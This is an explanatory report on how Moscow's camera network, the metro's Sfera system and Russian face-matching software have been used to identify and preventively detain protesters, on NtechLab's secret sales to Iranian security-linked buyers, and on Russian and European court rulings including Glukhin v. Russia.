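# Facial recognition against protesters and dissidents in Russia and Iran

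## How the cameras, software and photo databases fit together

Moscow police have used the city's cameras and facial recognition software to track down people who attended opposition rallies, and to stop known government critics in the metro before they could protest. Iran's authorities announced in 2022 that they would use facial recognition in public places to enforce the compulsory hijab law, and contracts that journalists revealed in March 2026 show that companies supplying its security services had already bought Russian face-matching software.

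Facial recognition uses the same technique in both countries. Software finds a face in a camera image and computes a face template, a list of numbers that lets a computer compare one face with another. Two pictures of the same person should give similar lists, and pictures of different people should give less similar ones. The software compares the new template with templates made from stored photographs and gives each comparison a similarity score, often shown as a percentage. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a report by OVD-Info, an independent monitoring group that records political detentions in Russia and gives legal help, quotes Yuri Malkov, a developer of such algorithms, as saying, "It's not a binary yes or no." The system reports a match when the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people the police want but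 also produces more false matches, in which two different people are reported as the same person.

The chance that police have the right person depends on how many photographs the software searched as well as on the similarity score, so a score of 78%, like those in some Moscow protest case files, does not mean a 78% chance of a correct match. Suppose photographs of two different people score high enough to count as a match once in every million comparisons. Searching for one face among 12 million passport photographs would then return about twelve strangers and at most one correct match, and all of them might have high scores. A search of 30,000 photographs would usually return no strangers. Anton Maltsev, a computer vision specialist, told OVD-Info that police could narrow a search by using phone billing records to identify who was near a rally. How often they do so is unknown. Ekaterina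 Abashina, a lawyer with the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, could find no rule setting the score police need before they act against someone.

Police can run the comparison on stored video or on a live feed, and this largely determines what kind of detention follows. In a recorded search, they look for a face in footage hours or months after the event, then detain someone who left the rally undisturbed at their home or workplace. In a live alert, the software compares every passing face with a watchlist of photographs of wanted people and notifies police within moments of a match. This makes preventive detention possible, where officers keep a person away from a protest without charging them with a new offence. Police can also combine the two by identifying someone in rally footage, adding them to a watchlist and waiting for a metro camera to detect them.

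### Moscow's network

Moscow's metro held inconclusive trials of facial recognition as early as 2011, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The city launched the present network in 2017. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech* (Masri, Reuters) cites the city's announcement that year of 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them connected to the recognition system. OVD-Info also dates the 3,000 to September 2017, while other accounts give about 3,000 for 2019. Both dates could be right, since Rudnitsky and Khrennikov (2019), writing for Bloomberg in October of that year, still described recognition as a pilot that led to the capture of up to ten wanted criminals a month.

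The authorities ran a larger trial during the 2018 football World Cup. Sergey Chemezov, who heads the state defence corporation Rostec, later said that about 500 cameras had used FindFace Security, a product of the Russian company NtechLab, and had led to about 180 detentions in several cities. Some were ordinary city cameras and others were in stadiums and the metro. Chemezov was not a neutral source, because Rostec owned part of NtechLab. NtechLab still advertises the tournament as a success. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports the company's claims that the system monitored 1.8 million visitors and could identify a person in two seconds.

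The network then grew very fast. In May 2019, Mayor Sergey Sobyanin announced plans for more than 200,000 cameras with facial recognition, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). By March 2020, the city had spent at least 3.3 billion roubles (about $50 million) on hardware and had more than 105,000 cameras with the technology, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. Biometric Update, a trade publication, cited a reported figure of 180,000 in 2022. Some sources count every camera in the network and others only those with facial recognition, but the rise from about 3,000 to more than 105,000 in two and a half years is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

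Video from Moscow's cameras goes to a central store, the ECHD, run by the city's Department of Information Technologies. A video analysis module called PARSIV is attached to it. In a 2019 note that OVD-Info found, Moscow's police wrote that PARSIV 2.0 cut the time needed to process a video archive and let officers identify people from cameras at the entrances of residential buildings. According to a Moscow City Court ruling, police with access to the store use its analytics to find people on the federal wanted list, people a court has banned from mass events and people under administrative supervision. Most people who simply attend a rally are in none of those groups.

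The department maintains that it never identifies anyone. According to Human Rights Watch's (2020) summary of its position, the system compares camera images with pictures on police lists and passes on the matches, and only the police know the names. But an officer of the Centre for Combating Extremism, a police unit that deals with political activists, told a court that the department had sent over footage of an April 2021 rally and a list of potential protesters. OVD-Info could not establish whether the police or the department had taken the initiative.

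Officially, cameras at building entrances and in courtyards store footage for five days, and those in places where crowds gather store it for thirty, with another thirty if someone reserves the footage. Yet police opened a case in November 2021 over rallies held the previous winter. Someone had evidently saved a copy in time, and the deletion rule gives little protection once police have one.

The metro has a separate system, Sfera, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia’s opaque facial recognition surveillance system*, which draws on a report by RKS Global, a group of anonymous researchers. Cameras photograph passengers at the gates, an algorithm compares each face with a database, and an operator can alert officers in the station. Passengers can also pay fares by facial recognition at the gates. In February 2021 the city set aside more than $10 million for cameras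 at 85 stations, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow To Expand Metro Facial Recognition Network* (2021). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine reported in *russia Is Deploying a Network of Total Surveillance* (2025) that the metro had begun installing turnstiles with built-in recognition and planned more than 4,500 of them by the end of 2031, though an agency of a state at war with Russia has its own reasons for publicising such plans.

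Moscow is the largest site of a national programme called Safe City, which links urban cameras and data systems. NtechLab's chief executive said in October 2023 that the company's recognition system worked in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021. Carlson and colleagues obtained leaked budget papers in which the presidential administration allocated at least 11.2 billion roubles for 2024 to 2026 to a platform for collecting the results of video analysis. One stated purpose was to check individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior".

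### Where the reference photographs come from

To identify a stranger on camera, the police need photographs already linked to names, and the Russian state holds a great many. In the case files it examined, OVD-Info found comparisons with passport photographs, some from passports no longer valid, and with photographs from social cards, which residents use for transport and benefits. Protesters also told the group about comparisons with pictures from their foreign-travel passports and social media pages. Several police databases appear in the files, including Russian Passport, which in practice holds data on invalid passports, and an integrated database that combines passport details with addresses and past prosecutions.

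The software probably matches faces mainly against passport photographs. Egor Burkov, another developer whom OVD-Info interviewed, thought social networks were too inconvenient to scan because the right account is hard to find and other people appear in the pictures. But Alexey Shlyapuzhnikov of Transparency International described a police search module, PSKOV, that does work with social networks.

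Activists have long suspected that police also compare faces with the pictures they take of detainees at stations, sometimes by force. OVD-Info found no documented case of this. Of 164 people who contacted the group after the April 2021 rally, police had photographed only 16 during an earlier detention, so for most of them the reference picture must have come from elsewhere. A law that came into force at the end of 2022 made the state the exclusive controller of biometric data such as facial images and voices. RKS Global suspects that this data is also used for surveillance but found no public evidence of it.

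### Anna Kuznetsova's report

In the summer of 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for Roskomsvoboda, tested how well the city guarded this system. She answered an advertisement for access to Moscow's face recognition cameras, paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent a photograph of herself. The seller did not ask who would use the results or how. Two days later, according to the journalist Bacchi, she received a list of the addresses where cameras had spotted her over the previous month. The list made it easy to work out where she lived and worked and what her daily habits were.

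OVD-Info says Kuznetsova found the seller on the darknet and the report drew on 79 city cameras, while Bacchi describes a Telegram advertisement and 79 snapshots. According to Human Rights Watch, the information about her whereabouts was correct in 71 percent of cases. One person's report is a tiny sample, but it came from the working system and she could compare it with her own memory, so it is a useful check on the vendors' figures.

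Two Moscow police officers pleaded guilty. The court fined them 10,000 and 20,000 roubles, roughly the price of one such search, and closed the case. The Department of Information Technologies told Bacchi that reports of illegal access were rare and that it sent them for investigation. Roskomsvoboda had documented at least seven cases that year of Moscow residents whose data was on sale online.

### Suppliers, chips and sanctions

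Moscow buys its recognition software from several companies. The 2022 contracts that Masri examined on Russia's state tender website cover four products: FindFace from NtechLab, Luna Platform from VisionLabs, FaceSDK from Tevian and Kipod from the Belarusian company Synesis. NtechLab first became known for a phone app that let users identify strangers in the street, which it marketed as a revolution in dating. VisionLabs belongs to MTS, Russia's largest mobile operator, and has its headquarters in the Netherlands. Staff of Moscow State University founded Tevian.

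At least three of the four companies have used American chips. NtechLab and VisionLabs ran their software on Nvidia graphics processors, according to Nvidia's website, and a document on Intel's website described how Synesis used Intel processors to speed up Kipod "for law enforcement". Reuters did not suggest that either chipmaker had breached sanctions. Both told Reuters that they had stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022 and could not always know how customers used their products. Russian customs records nevertheless show that at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products reached Russia through third parties between April and October 2022. Nvidia replied that it would stop doing business with any customer it found to be breaking US export law.

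The software companies mostly distanced themselves from the metro. An NtechLab spokesperson said that the metro had stopped using its technology as of 2022, cited a non-disclosure agreement about the rest of the city, and added that customers manage the software themselves. Anton Nazarkin, an executive at VisionLabs, said the company supplied Moscow through a third party and knew of no use in the metro beyond Face Pay, the voluntary payment system. Moscow's transport department had said publicly in December 2022 that Sfera uses VisionLabs technology, so either Nazarkin was poorly informed or the intermediary had told the company very little. Tevian did not answer. Synesis has called the sanctions against it "unfounded". NtechLab's early founders, who had signed an anti-war petition, told Carlson and colleagues that they had given up their shares and cut contact with the company.

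The EU and Britain sanctioned Synesis in December 2020 over the repression of activists in Belarus, and the United States followed after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In July 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) added NtechLab to the EU's human rights sanctions list, along with Tevian, Moscow's Department of Information Technologies, the Moscow police and Elektronnaya Moskva, a city-founded company that had run the software tenders. The Council said it listed NtechLab for supporting a system that police had used to detain journalists, opposition activists and men avoiding the draft. *EU sanctions 18 individuals and 5 entities* (2023), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, explains that such a listing freezes assets and forbids EU citizens and companies to make funds available to those listed.

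Since December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) has required a licence to send goods or technology subject to US export rules to NtechLab or Tevian, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Neither this measure nor the EU's names VisionLabs. Both mainly restrict what the listed companies can obtain from abroad, and do little to stop a Russian company from selling finished software to a buyer in a third country. NtechLab had found such buyers in Iran four years before the EU acted.

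### The Iranian purchases

The Iranian sales stayed secret until March 2026, when *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) described contracts leaked from Russian and Iranian companies. Their journalism organisation, Forbidden Stories, worked on the leak with Le Monde, Der Spiegel and other outlets. In the earliest document, from August 2019, NtechLab's chief executive at the time, Alexander Minin, authorised an Iranian start-up, Rasad Intelligent Technologies (Rasadco), to act as a "systems integration partner", the firm that fits the software to a customer's own cameras and databases. Another company, Kama, later took over from Rasadco in a merger. Abdelilah and Métézeau date the merger to two years after the agreement but also name Kama as the seller in a contract from November 2020, so the exact sequence is unclear.

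That 2020 contract covered searches of recorded images and video. For 4 billion rials, about €80,000 by the reporters' conversion, a company called BPO received a licence with no time limit. According to the contract, the software could identify "100 million faces", more than Iran's whole population, in under three seconds. Nima Fatemi, who founded the cybersecurity group Kandoo and reviewed the documents, said a state would want this because it can gather footage from cameras and social media during unrest, take its time identifying people, and arrest them once the streets are calm.

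The second large contract, from August 2021, was for live identification. It cost nearly 9 billion rials (about €180,000) and provided for 200 cameras and a database of 300 million "events", each a single identification of a face. If each camera registered 10,000 faces a day, the database would take five months to fill, so it could hold a detailed history of people's movements. Moscow's network has far more cameras. However, the licence did not limit its duration or the number of faces the buyer could enrol, and the contract alone does not show how far the system has grown since.

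Both euro figures imply an exchange rate of about 50,000 rials to the euro, close to the official rate. The rial was worth far less on the open market, so the real cost may have been much lower.

The second contract carries the stamps of two buyers, BPO and a company called Samaneh Gostar Amin, above a single signature. Samaneh Gostar Amin held shares in a subsidiary of Zaeem Technology Development Company, which provided IT services to the Revolutionary Guards, the defence ministry and the intelligence ministry. Abdelilah and Métézeau call BPO a shell company that the regime uses to hide its purchases. Le Monde's sources said only that it may be a front, according to Biometric Update's *Iran’s authorities using NtechLab’s live facial recognition to crush dissent*. Evidence of a link to the security services also comes from Kama. The reporters say its head belongs to the Revolutionary Guards,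 and an internal Kama document confirmed that the Guards and the intelligence ministry used the software. The contracts do not show whether they used it against protesters.

Civilian institutions were customers too. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran signed two contracts for "surveillance" in 2020, and the municipality of Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, paid 3 billion rials for a permanent licence.

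All the performance figures come from the seller's side. NtechLab claims in a promotional document that it can find a face among 500 million in less than a second with "98% probability", but that number means little without the threshold, the image quality and the rate of false matches. The Insider's *Investigation finds Iran secretly acquired the Russian facial recognition system FindFace* cites specialists who warn that such systems make mistakes, especially with poor images. Promotional videos from 2021 show the software running on real footage from the turnstiles of a Tehran metro station, Panzdah-e Khordad, with a green outline around each face and an estimated age, gender and emotion beside it. Another function, "interaction tracking", lists the people with whom a target appears. None of the companies or agencies that Forbidden Stories and its partners contacted replied.

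## Identifying people from recorded video after Moscow rallies

On 21 April 2021, people across Russia rallied for Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition politician. He had been on hunger strike for three weeks, and his supporters wanted the authorities to let doctors see him. Police detained at least 839 people in St Petersburg that evening, according to OVD-Info's *Suppression of the April 21 protests* (2021), and 48 in Moscow, where even the official estimate put the crowd at about 6,000. Over the next few days, Moscow police began going to people's homes. They were making after-the-fact detentions, which means detaining people for a past rally where they had not been arrested. Meduza's *Russian police arrest more than 100 people* (2021) gives 58 of these in the city in the week after the rally, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Detains 200 in Week After Navalny Protests* (2021) gives 84 by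 28 April. OVD-Info later put the total at more than a hundred.

Russian police had detained people after protests before, but on a smaller scale. OVD-Info counted 219 such detentions in 2018, usually one or two per event. Officers mostly detained politicians, journalists and activists they knew by sight, so they did not need software. In Khabarovsk, in the far east, police made 121 after-the-fact detentions during the protests of 2020, almost twice as many as at the protests themselves. Moscow police took up the practice on 31 January 2021, the day of a Navalny rally, when they detained many people for attending another one a week earlier.

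Leonid Gozman, an opposition politician, thought the calm on 21 April was deliberate. He said in RFE/RL's *Russia Unveils A New Tactic To Deter Dissent* that police used to detain 2 or 3 percent of a crowd and the rest went home relieved, but now everyone had to expect a knock at the door, perhaps a year later. Police do have a year to bring a case under the main article on rallies, compared with three months for most administrative offences, which are less serious than crimes. Dmitry Piskunov, a lawyer whose team was already representing five detainees, argued in Meduza's *Hard knocks* (2021) that visits to random participants demoralised the public more than rough arrests in the street. Both men were inferring a motive from what the police did. The mass arrests in St Petersburg show that any such policy was not national.

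### From the footage to the court

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from OVD-Info's January 2022 study, which drew on case files, court rulings and the accounts of people who had asked the group for help. In Moscow the footage usually came from the ECHD, the city's central video store. Some rulings record that a police unit requested the footage, others only that the unit "received" it. Officers added their own recordings and videos from Telegram and YouTube. They then put together a photo table, typically with a frame from a street camera next to a portrait from a passport or social card. A few tables included the similarity score and the name of the algorithm. Other files contained only a frame with a face circled in pen.

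Police then went looking for the person. They usually tried the registered address first, early in the morning or late in the evening, and sometimes waited outside for days. An officer showed one Moscow resident a picture from the camera at the entrance to the resident's building and said, "We know where you live." A man phoned a climbing instructor saying he wanted lessons for his child, and when she went to meet him she found plainclothes officers. A student refused to come to the station without a formal summons, so her dean asked her to come to the university, where police were waiting. Officers took another person out of a lesson at a school.

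At the station an officer drew up an offence report, which starts the court case. Most people faced part 5 of Article 20.2 of the Code of Administrative Offences, under which ordinary participants risk a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 roubles or up to forty hours of community service. The parts on blocking traffic and on repeat violations allow short jail terms, and police often held people charged under them until the hearing. On 25 April police entered the dormitory room of Artem Pugachev, a student, and held him for two days. In court, an assistant played a recording of a crowd passing an ordinary city camera, and the picture froze as Pugachev turned his face towards the camera. The judge sentenced him to ten days in jail. The longest sentence OVD-Info knew of was 25 days.

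A delayed case can also do more harm than an arrest at the rally. Once a person has three court decisions for rally offences within six months, the next protest can lead to criminal charges under Article 212.1 of the Criminal Code. The six-month limit applies to the dates the decisions take effect, so by choosing when to file, police can fit cases from rallies held much further apart into the same six months. Pugachev, who had one earlier case, told the group that he would now support protests only with money or encouragement.

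### Dmitry Ivanov's file

One of the clearest traces of the software is in the file on Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a Telegram channel called Protest MSU. Police drew up the offence report on 2 March 2021 over the Navalny rally of 23 January, under the part of Article 20.2 on blocking traffic. The file gives a similarity score of 77.87% between his face in the video and a photograph, and names the algorithm. According to the file, police established his presence "with the help of" PARSIV, the ECHD's video analysis module. They had also collected video from the entrance of the building where he lived.

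Ivanov was wearing a medical mask in the footage. Anton Maltsev, the computer vision specialist, told OVD-Info that recognition systems in shops had stopped working when customers put on masks. He said developers had retrained the systems within a month or two, with some loss of accuracy.

The file shows that software compared Ivanov's face with the footage and that police relied on the result. OVD-Info gives neither the threshold nor the number of photographs searched, so it is hard to judge how strong the score is as evidence. It is also unclear how his name first came up. Police may have searched a huge database for a match to an unknown masked face, or they may have started with Ivanov, a known activist, and looked for him in the video. A chance match would be less likely in the second case. The Moscow City Court has described the system as working in this second way, with police supplying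 a photograph and the software looking for that face in the camera images.

### How many of these cases involved facial recognition

OVD-Info recorded at least 454 after-the-fact detentions across Russia in 2021, 363 of them tied to the rallies of 21 April. The others followed the January rallies and two gatherings in Moscow in September. For many of these detentions, there is no direct evidence of how police found the person.

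For more detail, the group turned to 164 people who had contacted it about the April rallies and had learned from police or a court of photo or video evidence against them. Of these, 136 were in Moscow, according to OVD-Info's map data. Only 125 of the 164 saw the material. Police charged 99 under Article 20.2 and released 33 without a report. People who seek legal help are not a random sample of detainees, so these proportions may not hold for other detainees.

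Police released some of the 33 because the station could not play the video, and others because officers could not match them to the images. One lawyer proved that his client had been somewhere else. Police took another man off a train but could not tell whether he was in the four videos that supposedly showed him. Some of these people may have been false matches, though police might also have released the right person because the footage was poor.

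Official papers seldom name the technology. OVD-Info found references to it in only six first-instance rulings on rally cases in 2021, and in four of those the defence had used the term. Another seven rulings mention PARSIV. Courts publish their decisions late and incompletely, so there may be others. A few documents do name the technology explicitly. According to the police report on Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, the "Face Control facial recognition system" at a metro gate identified him on 2 February as a person under monitoring for the 23 January rally. The file on Elena Shuvalova, a member of Moscow's city parliament, includes a similarity score, as Ivanov's does.

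Masri and Reuters reviewed over 2,000 cases from Moscow's courts and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* shows that most cases relying on surveillance used footage from the city's Department of Information Technologies. Several cases explicitly mention a facial recognition algorithm, and some describe a comparison with passport photographs. Defendants appealed 153 of the guilty outcomes, and about 90% of those appeals failed. The review does not confirm that software identified the protester in each of the hundreds of arrests involving cameras. Those arrests probably also include many of the people in OVD-Info's count, so the two totals cannot be added.

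For most of the April detentions, the use of software is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Police picked little-known people out of a crowd of thousands within days, and some officers told detainees that a recognition system had found them. Police had detained only 37 of OVD-Info's 164 at earlier protests, so they had little reason to know the others' faces. But video evidence alone does not show that software made the identification, and police had other ways to find names. They charged some people over social media posts. During the Moscow rally, the BBC interviewed Aleksei Golovenko, a gastroenterologist whom police later detained. Hackers had also stolen data on Navalny's supporters from a protest website, and according to RFE/RL someone was using it to pressure employers. It is unknown whether police compared those names with the footage.

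OVD-Info later became less careful about this. Its report *The stalker state* (2023) lists at least 595 known cases in which the authorities used facial recognition against dissenters. Of these, 141 were preventive detentions. The remaining 454 exactly equal the group's total of after-the-fact detentions for 2021, so it seems to have counted every one of those detentions as a facial recognition case. The documents directly support a much smaller number, and the true figure is probably in between.

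### How Russian courts defended the practice

Judges often accepted an officer's statement that he had "identified" someone and asked nothing further. When defendants challenged the technology, the Moscow City Court gave the fullest answer on 18 May 2021, in the case of Andrei Petrukhin, whom a court had fined over the 21 April rally. It agreed with the city's technology department that the system only matches images and that only the police know the names. It concluded that the algorithm handles no personal data.

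OVD-Info replied that Russian law defines biometric personal data partly by its use. The definition covers physical characteristics that can establish who someone is and that the operator uses for that purpose. Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for personal data, has itself explained that video becomes biometric data once someone processes it to identify a particular person. OVD-Info's argument is stronger, because the match still serves to identify a person even if one agency matches the faces and another holds the names.

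If the data is biometric, police need either written consent or a legal exception. They often relied on the exception for investigative activities, but the Constitutional Court held in 1998 that police may carry out such activities only for crimes and must stop if the offence turns out to be administrative. That ruling supports OVD-Info's position, but the same court made the position less secure in 2020 when it decided that evidence of an administrative offence is not inadmissible just because a criminal investigation turned it up. The 2020 decision concerned test purchases, however, and OVD-Info argues that police had no suspected crime to investigate at the rallies.

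Another defence was that the cameras monitor places rather than particular people. Moscow's human rights commissioner, Tatyana Potyaeva, and the City Court both cited the Civil Code, which allows a person's image to be used without consent if it was filmed in a public place or if the use serves the public interest. This defence may hold for footage that nobody searches, but once software has picked out a face and police have charged that person, the system has clearly been used to find them. OVD-Info adds that the Civil Code governs private dealings and does not give police any powers.

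The Savelovsky District Court also held that the system protects security and that police may request whatever information they need for administrative cases. OVD-Info accepts the aim of protecting security but says that only a law can set out when police may scan people's faces, and that no such law exists for administrative offences. It also argues that the technology's main purpose must be political, since police do not use it on a large scale against jaywalkers or fare dodgers. This argument is weaker, because the group's own study mentions PARSIV in 2020 cases about breaches of pandemic rules.

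Among Moscow cases with signs of facial recognition, OVD-Info found six that judges had closed and ten that they had returned to the police between January and 20 July 2021. One judge in the Zelenograd district closed all six in a single day. Some of the reasons were technical, such as errors in the report or an expired deadline, but others concerned the identification. A judge at the Perovsky District Court, which returned five cases, wrote that the material showed only that "passers-by are walking on the sidewalk". Police had kept the facial recognition software out of the papers, so nothing in the file explained how the officers, who had not been at the rally, knew that one of the passers-by was the defendant.

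Golovenko also went free after prosecutors produced a 15-second clip of him walking down a street. He told RFE/RL that public support from other doctors had probably helped.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The most important ruling from outside Russia concerned an earlier and much smaller protest. In August 2019, police arrested the activist Konstantin Kotov under Article 212.1, the law on repeated rally offences. On 23 August, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov holding a banner about the case. Photographs and a video appeared on a public Telegram channel, where the metro's anti-extremism police found them. By 26 August, the police had Glukhin's name and address. On 30 August, officers went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later police arrested him at a metro station. According to Glukhin, they told him that the metro's facial recognition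 cameras had identified him.

In Russia, a lone protester does not have to notify the authorities unless the protest involves a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was one, because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283). After losing his appeal, he complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on his case in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* describes the ruling as the first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights.

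No official record showed that police had used facial recognition, so the Court had to infer it. The Telegram images contained no identifying information about Glukhin, yet police identified him in less than two days and did not explain how in their report. Russian law did not require them to record their use of facial recognition or tell the person concerned, so Glukhin had little chance of proving they had used it. When the Court asked the Russian government directly, it did not answer and instead cited a decree requiring metro cameras that can identify wanted people. The Court took this as an implicit admission. It also relied on OVD-Info's study as evidence of a wider practice. It concluded that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify Glukhin from the Telegram images and then, with live cameras, to find him in the metro.

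This was a reasonable conclusion, given that only the government knew the answer and it would not give it. The conclusion is less certain for the live search, because a live alert needs some kind of watchlist and the government maintained that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted persons. The judgment also does not independently confirm OVD-Info's broader findings, because it partly rests on them.

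On 4 July 2023, the judges unanimously found two violations, the first of Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression. Glukhin's protest had been peaceful and disrupted nothing, and the Russian courts had considered only the need to punish him for failing to give notice. The Court also doubted that anyone could have foreseen which objects the notification rule covered.

The Court also found a violation of Article 8, which protects private life. It agreed with Glukhin that police could not rely on the law on investigative activities, because his offence was administrative. It accepted that other rules, including the Police Act, gave them some legal basis, which is more than OVD-Info had conceded. But it had "strong doubts" about the quality of those rules, which did not limit the situations in which police could use facial recognition or the people they could target.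 The Court decided the issue on whether the measures were necessary in a democratic society. It considered facial recognition highly intrusive, especially when live, and noted that the data revealed Glukhin's political opinions. His offence was minor and had endangered nobody, so the Court found no "pressing social need" for the measures. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

In *European Court of Human Rights*, ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that had intervened in the case, welcomed the ruling as "groundbreaking". Some legal scholars were less satisfied because the Court expressly declined to decide whether police facial recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, argued that the Court had missed a chance to settle whether the technology is compatible with human rights at all. Zalnieriute (2023) accused the Court of "procedural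 fetishism". *The use of facial recognition technologies in the context of peaceful protest* (Gabrielli, 2025) summarises her argument that the focus on missing safeguards implicitly endorses the technology wherever effective safeguards exist.

That criticism is fair when applied to the passages on the quality of Russian law, but less fair when applied to the outcome. The Court saw no pressing need to use facial recognition against a peaceful protester over a minor offence, and better safeguards would not have changed that. It did not decide harder cases, such as scanning a crowd for someone suspected of a serious crime.

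The judgment had little effect in Russia, which had ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022. Russia remained bound by rulings on earlier events, but OVD-Info pointed out a month after the judgment that the country had refused to comply with them. The European Court of Human Rights still works through older complaints, and in 2025 it delivered 156 judgments on Russia, 153 of which found at least one violation. Protesters whom Moscow police have tracked down for rallies held since September 2022 cannot take their cases to the Court.

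## Stopping people in the Moscow metro

Some of the best descriptions of live alerts in the Moscow metro come from court papers. By the end of 2022, people whom police had stopped there had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, asking judges to declare the use of Sfera and their detentions unlawful. They lost every known case at first instance. *The stalker state* (OVD-Info, 2023) reproduces excerpts from court decisions and official replies, which describe the procedure from the police side.

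### From the gate to the police room

When a face at the ticket gates matches one on the watchlist, a Sfera operator alerts officers at the station. According to a decision of the Nikulinsky District Court, two officers received a text alert at about 1 p.m. on 22 August 2022 that a woman on Sfera's wanted list "for participation in a rally" had entered Novoperedelkino station. They had her leave the train and took her to the police unit. She gave her name, and they checked it in a regional police database and wrote up a statement. The case papers also record a fine of 50,000 roubles for "discrediting" the armed forces, a charge Russia uses against critics of the war in Ukraine.

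According to another decision by the same court, an operator signalled at about 19:44 on 30 September 2022 that someone "resembling" a listed man was passing through the north entrance hall of Krasnye Vorota station. Police detained him on the platform at 19:46. He had been under surveillance since 16:59 on 21 September, the day President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation. The timing suggests that the authorities listed him because they expected protests against the draft, though the court excerpt gives no reason.

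The system may also keep a history of listed people's journeys. Sergei Pinchuk, a courier whom police stopped seconds after he entered the metro in May 2022, told Masri that the officer had about ten photographs of him on a handheld device, all apparently from metro security cameras on different dates.

Nobody outside the authorities knows who adds activists to the list. OVD-Info reports that in some cases police admitted listing people because of earlier prosecutions over rallies. Moscow's transport department refused to tell a court the legal status of people on Sfera's lists. It argued that the lawsuit could expose "specific technical tools" of its security unit, though the question was more about law than technology. Someone already fined for attending a rally is not a fugitive, and the European Court of Human Rights found in Glukhin's case that Russian law did not limit whom police could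 target.

### The first cases, in early 2021

Russian police were using facial recognition to stop people on their way to protests by January 2021, about a year before the invasion of Ukraine. Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021) describes how police stopped Georgy Malets, a 30-year-old photo blogger, in the metro on his way to the Navalny rally of 31 January 2021. They told him that a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him, then questioned him for four hours as a witness in a criminal case about earlier rallies, and he missed the protest. Before the same rally, police also detained Samariddin Radzhabov in the metro and later released him. A court had tried him for throwing a plastic bottle at an officer in 2019. Masri's investigation for Reuters, published in March 2023, dated the use of facial recognition to prevent protests to after the invasion in February 2022, and Daria Korolenko, a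 lawyer with OVD-Info, called it "a new practice".

Two days after that rally, the alert for the municipal deputy Vladimir Zalishchak at Krylatskoye station led police to detain him. Police again used alerts to detain someone after a gathering in September 2021, when they stopped Sergei Obukhov, a Communist member of parliament, in the metro after an event in central Moscow. According to OVD-Info, they showed him a phone with a video frame next to an old photograph of him.

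Malets recognised the officers' picture of him from his social media profile. A law enforcement source told the TASS news agency at the time that the system used a database of regular protesters. Police also stopped Mikhail Schulmann, the husband of the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann, after a protest, telling him that "face control had reacted". IPI's *Russia*, an article by the International Press Institute, a press freedom group, probably describes the same case with his name spelled differently. It quotes Sarkis Darbinyan of Roskomsvoboda as saying that the photograph came from a 2012 article about an attack on the man. An officer compiling a list of known critics can copy a good picture of each, although the developer Egor Burkov's objection that social networks are inconvenient to scan may hold for unknown people in a crowd.

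These cases show that some of what police did in 2022 had begun earlier. In 2021 they already had a list of protesters and used it to keep at least some of them from a rally. The legal pretext they gave Malets and Schulmann was that each was a witness in a criminal case. In 2022 police stopped many more people and often told them plainly that the aim was to prevent a protest.

### The detentions of 2022

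OVD-Info counted at least 141 people whom police detained preventively in 2022 with the help of facial recognition. Reuters' timeline, *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, shows 37 people detained on 9 May (Victory Day), 43 on 12 June (Russia Day), 41 on 22 August (Flag Day) and nine on 22 September, the day after Putin announced the mobilisation. These four dates account for 130 of the 141 people. The timeline also marks 30 September, when Putin signed documents to annex four Ukrainian regions, but gives no figure for that day.

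On holidays, police detained people whether or not they showed any sign of going to a protest. On Russia Day, officers told some activists they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). At least 67 people were in detention across the country that day, so the Moscow metro probably accounted for almost two-thirds of the known cases. Asya Kazantseva, a science journalist, said police made her write a statement about a "prophylactic conversation", recording their view that people who had been detained before should not be in the metro on Russia Day.

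Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All but one said they had understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said that officials had mentioned Sfera. Police responded to the alerts within seconds or minutes. They held people at metro or police stations for 10 minutes to 18 hours. Seven said police told them the purpose was to stop them protesting. At least 12 signed a document before their release, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. Police charged none of the 29 with an offence.

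Many of the people interviewed were not on their way to a protest. One man was going to the theatre with his wife and children, and a woman was taking her mother to the doctor. All were critics of the Kremlin, and most had joined protests before. They were not a random sample, so the proportions cannot be applied to everyone police stopped. People who agree to talk to a foreign news agency may have had more contact with the police than most, and those still in custody could not have taken part. The absence of charges may not apply to all detainees either. IPI reports that police later released all but five of the 37 people detained on 9 May.

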